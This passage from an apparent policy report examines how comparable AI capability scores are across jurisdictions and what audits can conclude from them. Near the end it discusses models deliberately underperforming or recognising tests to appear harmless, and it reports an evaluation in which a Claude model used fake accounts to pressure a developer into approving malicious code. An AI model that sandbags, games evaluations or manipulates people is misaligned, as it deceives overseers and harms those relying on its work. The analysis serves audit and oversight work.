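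The reading scores differed by more than nine points, although no team had made a mistake. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining the instructions, while the UK and Singapore teams used basic ones. The UK and US teams gave margins of only 0.4 and 0.3 points for their scores, which evidently left out the much larger effect of the choice of prompt. A law with a threshold of 80 would have covered the model if regulators used the US score, but not if they used either of the others.

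The US and UK institutes also both tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work covers more risks for the same effort, but it means the results can't provide a second comparison or be used to check each other.

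By the third exercise, the institutes were agreeing on the set-up first. For the cybersecurity tasks, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia each started from a common baseline and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and raising the temperature worsened the performance of only one of the two models. Doubling the token limit barely improved results, even for the model that repeatedly reached it. These results are more reassuring than the pilot's, but they cover only two models and two benchmarks, so an evaluator can't assume that a setting that was harmless here will be harmless on a new test.

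NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now recommends using the same graders and scoring rules for every model, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out the best a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, so identical prompts can be unfair. However, how well a prompt is tailored to a model depends on the evaluator's skill and budget. If one laboratory spends a week refining prompts and another spends an afternoon, their scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Auditors who compare such scores need to know how much effort went into each.

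### What triggers legal duties in different countries

Most laws on advanced AI don't use scores, so even a perfectly comparable score may be irrelevant to another country's law. The table describes the main triggers in the laws as adopted.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duties | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Capability, compute, users |
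| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | A model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; further duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Compute, revenue |
| New York: RAISE Act (signed December 2025, with agreed amendments) | Closely follows California | Compute, revenue |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act (in force January 2026) | Safety duties from $10^{26}$ operations, with further criteria; separate duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring | Compute, use |
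| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Offering a service to the public; security assessment and registration if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people | Use and social influence |
| United Kingdom | No general statute for advanced models; the AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers | None |

None of these triggers mentions reasoning, planning, perception or metacognition. The EU comes closest, because the designation criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include a model's autonomy and how well it adapts to learning new tasks, but the Act does not set a score.

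Similar terms can also refer to different constructs. EU law uses "high-impact" to describe a model's capabilities, while South Korean law uses it to describe where someone uses an AI system. A weak model that screens job applicants could therefore count as high-impact under South Korean law but fall far short of high-impact capabilities under EU law.

Findings about computation transfer most easily between jurisdictions, but only from a higher threshold to a lower one. A model above California's threshold is also above the EU's, provided both count the same operations. But Llama-3.1-405B is above the EU's threshold and below those of California and South Korea. Regulators can't use a finding about revenue if their law doesn't mention revenue.

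A regulator could sensibly accept a capability measurement from a foreign laboratory and draw its own legal conclusion. A finding that one version of a model solved 62% of a set of tasks with certain tools can be as true in South Korea as in the EU, but whether the model has "high-impact capabilities" depends on EU law and on which other models exist at the time. According to NAAIMES, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test from Singapore or Japan could meet those requirements if the laboratory supplied its settings, its logs and its reasons for choosing the tasks.

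Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may carry out the required assessments of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices. The article doesn't cover the classification of general-purpose models.

### Standards for tests and laboratories

International standards could make such acceptance easier, but the best-known ones don't define a scale of ability. ISO/IEC 42001, issued in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, so a certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures but doesn't show what its model can do. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure and report the performance of systems that sort things into categories, so it is much more useful for a program that detects tumours in scans than for a general-purpose model.

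Two older standards, neither written for AI, may help more. ISO/IEC 17025 sets competence requirements for testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organisers of *proficiency tests*, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare their results. The 2024 pilot was in effect a small proficiency test with Llama as the sample, and it revealed a fault in one laboratory's set-up. Regular rounds would give a regulator some reason to trust a foreign laboratory's later results.

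Guidance specific to AI models is newer and narrower. The NAAIMES document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and mainly covers automatically graded tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of propensities and how to interpret results. The lack of guidance on interpretation matters most for comparability, because two laboratories could follow every recommendation and still disagree about what a score of 62% means.

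In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute expects shared practices to make evaluations more comparable and says that the network will turn to agents next. According to the institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members had earlier failed to agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. A flexible template could let a laboratory omit the token limit or the number of attempts, which would prevent another laboratory from repeating the test.

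### The case against one shared test

Countries have good reasons not to adopt a single test. A ministry in Nairobi that wants a model to advise farmers in Kiswahili would learn little from a benchmark of American competition mathematics. The network's members agree that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures. A common test would probably also favour whoever wrote it, and governments know this. The US institute, CAISI (2026), promises to use the network's discussions to promote rigorous measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests".

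Differences in risk tolerance are a weaker objection to comparing scores across jurisdictions. If one country accepts a 5% chance of failure and another only 1%, they need different thresholds, but they can still use the same measurement.

The objection about training is stronger. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. If every major market relied on one test, developers would have a much greater incentive to do this. Any mistake in that test would also affect all of those markets. The three institutes in the pilot found the faulty GSM8K score because they had run the benchmark separately and could compare results. If the other two had accepted Singapore's first figure, all three would have relied on a wrong score.

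These arguments are stronger against identical questions than against a common scale. Countries could agree on the definition of an ability, the grading rules and the contents of a report, then write most of their own questions. A small set of shared questions would link the national tests, and laboratories would all test the same few open-weight models to check whether their results agree.

The shared questions would have to stay secret to remain useful, so countries would have to trust one another with them. This may be easy for school mathematics. But UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends withholding the sensitive details of questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons, to prevent misuse and contamination. Foreign experts may therefore be unable to inspect the questions behind the scores in the areas where governments most want to compare results.

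## What an audit can conclude from capability scores

An insurer or regulator cannot act on a score of 62% on a cybersecurity test alone. Someone would also have to show that real attacks require the skills tested, and that the company sells the same model the auditor tested. Premises like these usually have less evidence than the score does, and an audit conclusion is no better supported than its weakest premise.

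Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, sets out three questions about a system: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence connects the two? Batalis (2026) asks much the same questions about AI safety evaluations in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, arguing that such evaluations are experiments like any other.

### What an auditor needs from a metric

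*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside auditors could check the companies that build the most advanced AI. The auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have some interest in the demand for audits.

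An auditor first needs a stated criterion. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the question, the metric and the standard for success before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a company whose model scores 58% could then set the danger threshold at 60%. Criteria also change between audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological or chemical weapons. The changes may well be improvements, but an auditor who compares two of the company's reports has to check that "below the threshold" refers to the same threshold in both.

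Another auditor should be able to trace the result and repeat the test. This requires a record of the model version, the settings, the model's answer to every item and the reasons for any judgement calls. The auditor must also know the likely error, including the error from prompts, graders and token limits that ordinary margins of error leave out.

Finally, the evaluator must be free to choose the method and report the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and ways of bringing out a model's abilities, instead of confirming that the company ran its preferred test correctly. Payment should not depend on the findings, though even then an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

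Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet. Cotra (2026) thinks this makes talk of "auditing" premature for the risk of humans losing control of AI (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. This is a strong objection to auditing the claim that "risk is low", but a much weaker one to auditing a claim such as "this version solved 62% of these tasks with these tools", which an auditor can check today.

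### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The example conclusions below paraphrase theirs.

| Level | Time and access | Example conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly queries to the model | In three weeks, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
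| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, records and staff | We reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models | We can see all major training runs, and none above the agreed size went undisclosed | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
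| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and hardware checks | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the higher levels. The extra cost makes sense where a wrong conclusion would do more damage or the company has more reason to cut corners.

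A test can be flawed even in an audit at a higher level, because the levels mostly describe how much the auditor has to take on trust. An AAL-2 auditor could faithfully reproduce a company's test along with its flaws, such as the token limit that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's score. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check separately that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, but a reader who sees only "AAL-2" can't tell how well the auditor did this.

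### Access to a company and freedom to report

Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

More access would help, but access is not itself evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. Suppose an evaluator spends a month inside a company, reads every log and reports no cause for alarm. If nobody decided beforehand what would have been alarming, the evaluator might have written the same report about a much more dangerous model. A one-day test that the model could have failed may be better evidence.

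Anthropic and OpenAI quickly changed their terms for outside evaluators in late 2026. Anthropic described its new arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The evaluation group METR had produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms. It had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published in November.

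| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review at Anthropic | The company's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Extensive non-public information | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR | Employee-like access for six METR staff | No veto; can require narrow redactions |
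| OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Embedded work within an agreed scope | Evaluators publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Of METR's two pieces of work, the one with deeper access led to the report that outsiders have to take more on trust. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its competitors. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but outsiders cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce any meaningful oversight.

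*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind pilot that used cryptographically secure environments for such tests. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing organisation AVERI took no pay for its audit of DeepMind. These arrangements protect the secrecy of the questions and the auditor's independence, but they don't ensure that the questions are good.

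### "This model falls under the rules"

For the EU AI Act's upper threshold, the conclusion would need these premises:

1. The law sets a capability that brings a model under the rules.
2. The tests measure that capability.
3. The model's score passes the line by more than the likely error.
4. The models it is compared with took the tests under the same conditions.
5. The model on the market is the one the auditor tested.

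The first premise fails today because the Act sets no score. An auditor can still confirm the amount of training computation or supply evidence for a European Commission decision. If the Commission adopted one of the proposed scoring methods, the third and fourth premises would become the hard ones to establish.

Companies' published scores are a poor basis for comparing models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI, from o3-mini onwards, used 477 of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, where it gave details, averaged its scores over four trials. Google averaged over ten trials for Gemini 3 and seems to have used every task. A model that solves 75% of the 477 tasks could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23. An auditor comparing models near a threshold would have to run the tests again.

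Brundage and colleagues also use capability to decide which companies should face audits. They cover general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk than computation or spending. A rule based on the computation used in a model's initial training, for example, misses gains from later reinforcement learning and from letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

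Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds based on computation or revenue would be easier to administer than their own definition, and that companies could predict whether they would be covered. They add that catching specialised systems that general benchmarks miss might require separate thresholds for particular risks. A time-based threshold also depends on the pace of progress. They expect a slowdown to leave very few systems in scope, but it seems at least as likely to leave many, because competitors would catch up with the leader.

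Capability seems a better trigger for an audit than for a legal status. If an imprecise score wrongly triggers an AAL-1 audit, the company loses some time and a few hundred thousand dollars, but it can show the auditor why the score was misleading.

### "This modified model is effectively new"

A company may train a model further after an auditor has tested it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers when such a change should produce a new model under the EU AI Act. The study was written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but is not official policy. It focuses on changes in a model's behaviour and offers two ways to measure them.

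One compares ability profiles, using the same four domains that Burden and colleagues chose for the Act's lower threshold. If $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's score in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's, the distance is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

A model that gains 0.4 levels in one domain and loses 0.2 in another has moved by 0.6. The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single change because it adds up over successive modifications in the same direction. Three updates that each raise one ability by 0.3 produce a total distance of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the third version would count as new compared with the original, but no version would count as new compared with the one before it. An auditor should therefore compare a model with the last version that was audited.

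Random error also adds up, because chance rises and falls in the scores both increase the distance. If each ability score has a standard error of 0.1 levels, testing one unchanged model twice would give an average distance of about 0.45, and 0.6 would not be unusual. A regulator would have to set the threshold well above these distances or obtain more precise scores.

The other method compares answers to individual questions. It uses a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

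$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. The value is 1 when two models give identical, fully confident answers and about 0 when the models are unrelated. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, but a simpler version uses only the chosen answers.

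The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose both versions get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, with the same success rate at every level of difficulty, but never miss the same question. Their ability profiles are identical, yet the versions give the same answer to only 60 questions. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 65 on average, so CAPA is −0.15.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 such questions right, and training then teaches it to answer the 50 hardest, all of which it had failed, without changing any other answer. CAPA is still 0.84, which looks like a minor change, but the model's ability scores could rise sharply because it now solves the hardest questions.

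Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer ability profiles for the legal question because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Regulators could also reuse results from the model's original classification. The researchers accept that these profiles overlook improvement on a few specific tasks, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

An auditor could defend the conclusion that a model is new if its profile has changed by clearly more than a repeat test would explain and the authorities have set a threshold. It is much riskier to conclude that nothing important has changed and the earlier audit still holds. Extra training in chemistry might barely affect scores in the four domains, because none of them measures knowledge. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests changes a propensity and could leave every ability score unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues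 suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave that for future work.

Full retesting after every change would be expensive, so another option is to use proxies for the size of the change, such as the cost of the modification, the computation and the amount of data. Experiments would first need to test these proxies. For example, researchers could store a model's parameters at 8, 6 and 4 bits of precision and check whether the precision predicts how much the model's ability profile changes. A single proxy threshold is unlikely to suit every kind of change, because removing a skill is much easier than adding one.

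None of this helps if the auditor doesn't know that the model has changed. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors build a statistical signature, or "fingerprint", of the tested model and compare it with that of the model customers use. They mention an early project, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in fingerprints through companies' public interfaces. A changed fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should reopen an audit. Prompts and tools matter too. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave them out because they don't alter the underlying model, but a new tool can greatly change what a product can do.

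### "This system suits this job"

If a housing office wants an AI system to sort repair requests by urgency, an ability profile might show that a system is strong in language and reasoning. Before concluding that the system suits the job, an auditor also needs to know what the job requires, whether those abilities carry over to the office's own forms and software, and how many mistakes the office can tolerate.

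The first of these is already difficult. Even Prunty and colleagues' workplace survey measured how important each ability is to a job but not how much of it the job requires.

Test results are even weaker evidence of how a system will perform in the workplace. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about performance in real use or about who bears the consequences of errors. They want organisations to keep evaluating systems after adopting them. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that many existing evaluation methods are a poor fit for agents that act on their own over long periods.

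A profile can therefore support the conclusion that a system is worth a supervised trial, and the trial can support a stronger conclusion. If the office tries the system on 500 requests and it marks five gas leaks or similar dangers as routine, the estimated rate of this error is 1% of requests, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often the present staff make the same mistake, so the office should measure that too.

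### "This model is too limited to cause this harm"

Companies and auditors often argue from what a model can't do. The full argument needs more than a low score:

1. Causing the harm takes a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would have done well on the tests.
3. This model did badly on them.
4. Better tools, more attempts or a skilled user would not make up for what it lacks.

The score establishes only the third premise. The first depends on experts having thought of every practical route to the harm, and the fourth can become false after the audit without any change to the model.

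Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low. In a review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their main reason for agreeing would not apply to a more capable model with the same safeguards and the same evidence about its alignment.

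A conclusion that an audit draws from capability scores can suddenly stop being true. Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps and one failure ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the project about 11% of the time, rising to 35% at 90% per step and 60% at 95%. Real projects allow for retries and human help, but the example shows how a modest gain on a test could remove most of a safety margin. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its risk assessment.

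METR's other reviews also show how narrow the margin can be. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models automating research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. METR published that review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed.

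An audit that relies on a model's inability to do something needs an expiry condition. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic included something like one in 2025, when it argued that its assessment of two models also covered future models within a specified scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For a finding of inability, the obvious triggers are a more capable model, a new tool, or a better score obtained with more effort.

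### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

A model rarely solves a difficult, well-protected test by accident, but it can fail for many reasons besides lack of ability. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 70% of the time, because the prompts or settings sometimes limit its performance, and a model without it passes 2% of the time. A pass raises the auditor's estimate to 97%, while a failure lowers it only to 23%.

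Better testing makes a failure more informative. If a capable model would pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers the estimated probability that the model is capable to 5%. Repeating the first test wouldn't have the same effect if the same poor prompt held the model back each time.

Incentives make the problem worse. A company advertising a model wants high scores, but a company benefits from low ones if it is trying to stay below a legal threshold or show that its model is harmless. It might then put little effort into testing, or arrange for the model to do badly. AAL-1 audits can't detect deliberate concealment, so they give little protection against this.

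Apollo Research (2026), a group that evaluates AI for deception, warns that a system that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently in use. This is mostly a problem for tests of what a model tends to do, but a model could also hide an ability.

An evaluator and a developer may disagree about what a test shows. In a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

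Researchers have suggested that auditors do their own elicitation and test versions without safety filters, so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. Auditors can also compare the score with the company's internal results and with the scores of closely related models, and investigate any unexplained dip. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, which might show that the model recognises a test even when its answers don't. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion.

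These checks make underperformance harder to hide, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of it they would catch. An auditor can defend a finding that the methods tried produced no evidence of an ability, but would need much more evidence to conclude that the model lacks it.

### Testing for the hazard or for general abilities

All four conclusions are about a particular rule, change, job or harm, so an auditor might reasonably skip scores for reasoning or planning and test that directly. To find out whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, experts can build a practice network and see how far the model gets. This leaves fewer inferences that could be wrong, because the auditor doesn't have to settle how much planning an intrusion takes or whether a planning score of 4.1 means the same for a machine as for a person.

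For a specific, known hazard, a good direct test should normally outweigh an ability score. General scores can miss specialised dangers, and a detailed ability profile may add little, because the evidence so far suggests that one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models on ordinary benchmarks. Third-party evaluators already concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, according to Brundage and colleagues.

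Auditors can only test for hazards that someone has thought of. A company might audit a chatbot for dangerous advice and then let the same model negotiate contracts or run a warehouse. The old tests covered neither use, and good new ones could take months to write. In the meantime, ability scores give an auditor some evidence of how the model might perform. ADeLe's demand ratings predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a language model trained on past questions did.

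An unfamiliar benchmark does have that advantage, but its scores may still not predict how a system performs in use. Agents that could write a valid plan often failed to carry one out, so a good planning score would have been a poor guide to their performance in the warehouse. This is a greater concern when the predicted harm is rare and serious, because an auditor can't wait for failures to show that the prediction was wrong.

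General scores seem most useful to an auditor for deciding what to test next. If a new model scores half a level higher on planning than the one in the last audit, the auditor has a reason to repeat the network test before relying on the old result. Even if the score hasn't changed, the auditor should repeat the test when the model gets new tools.
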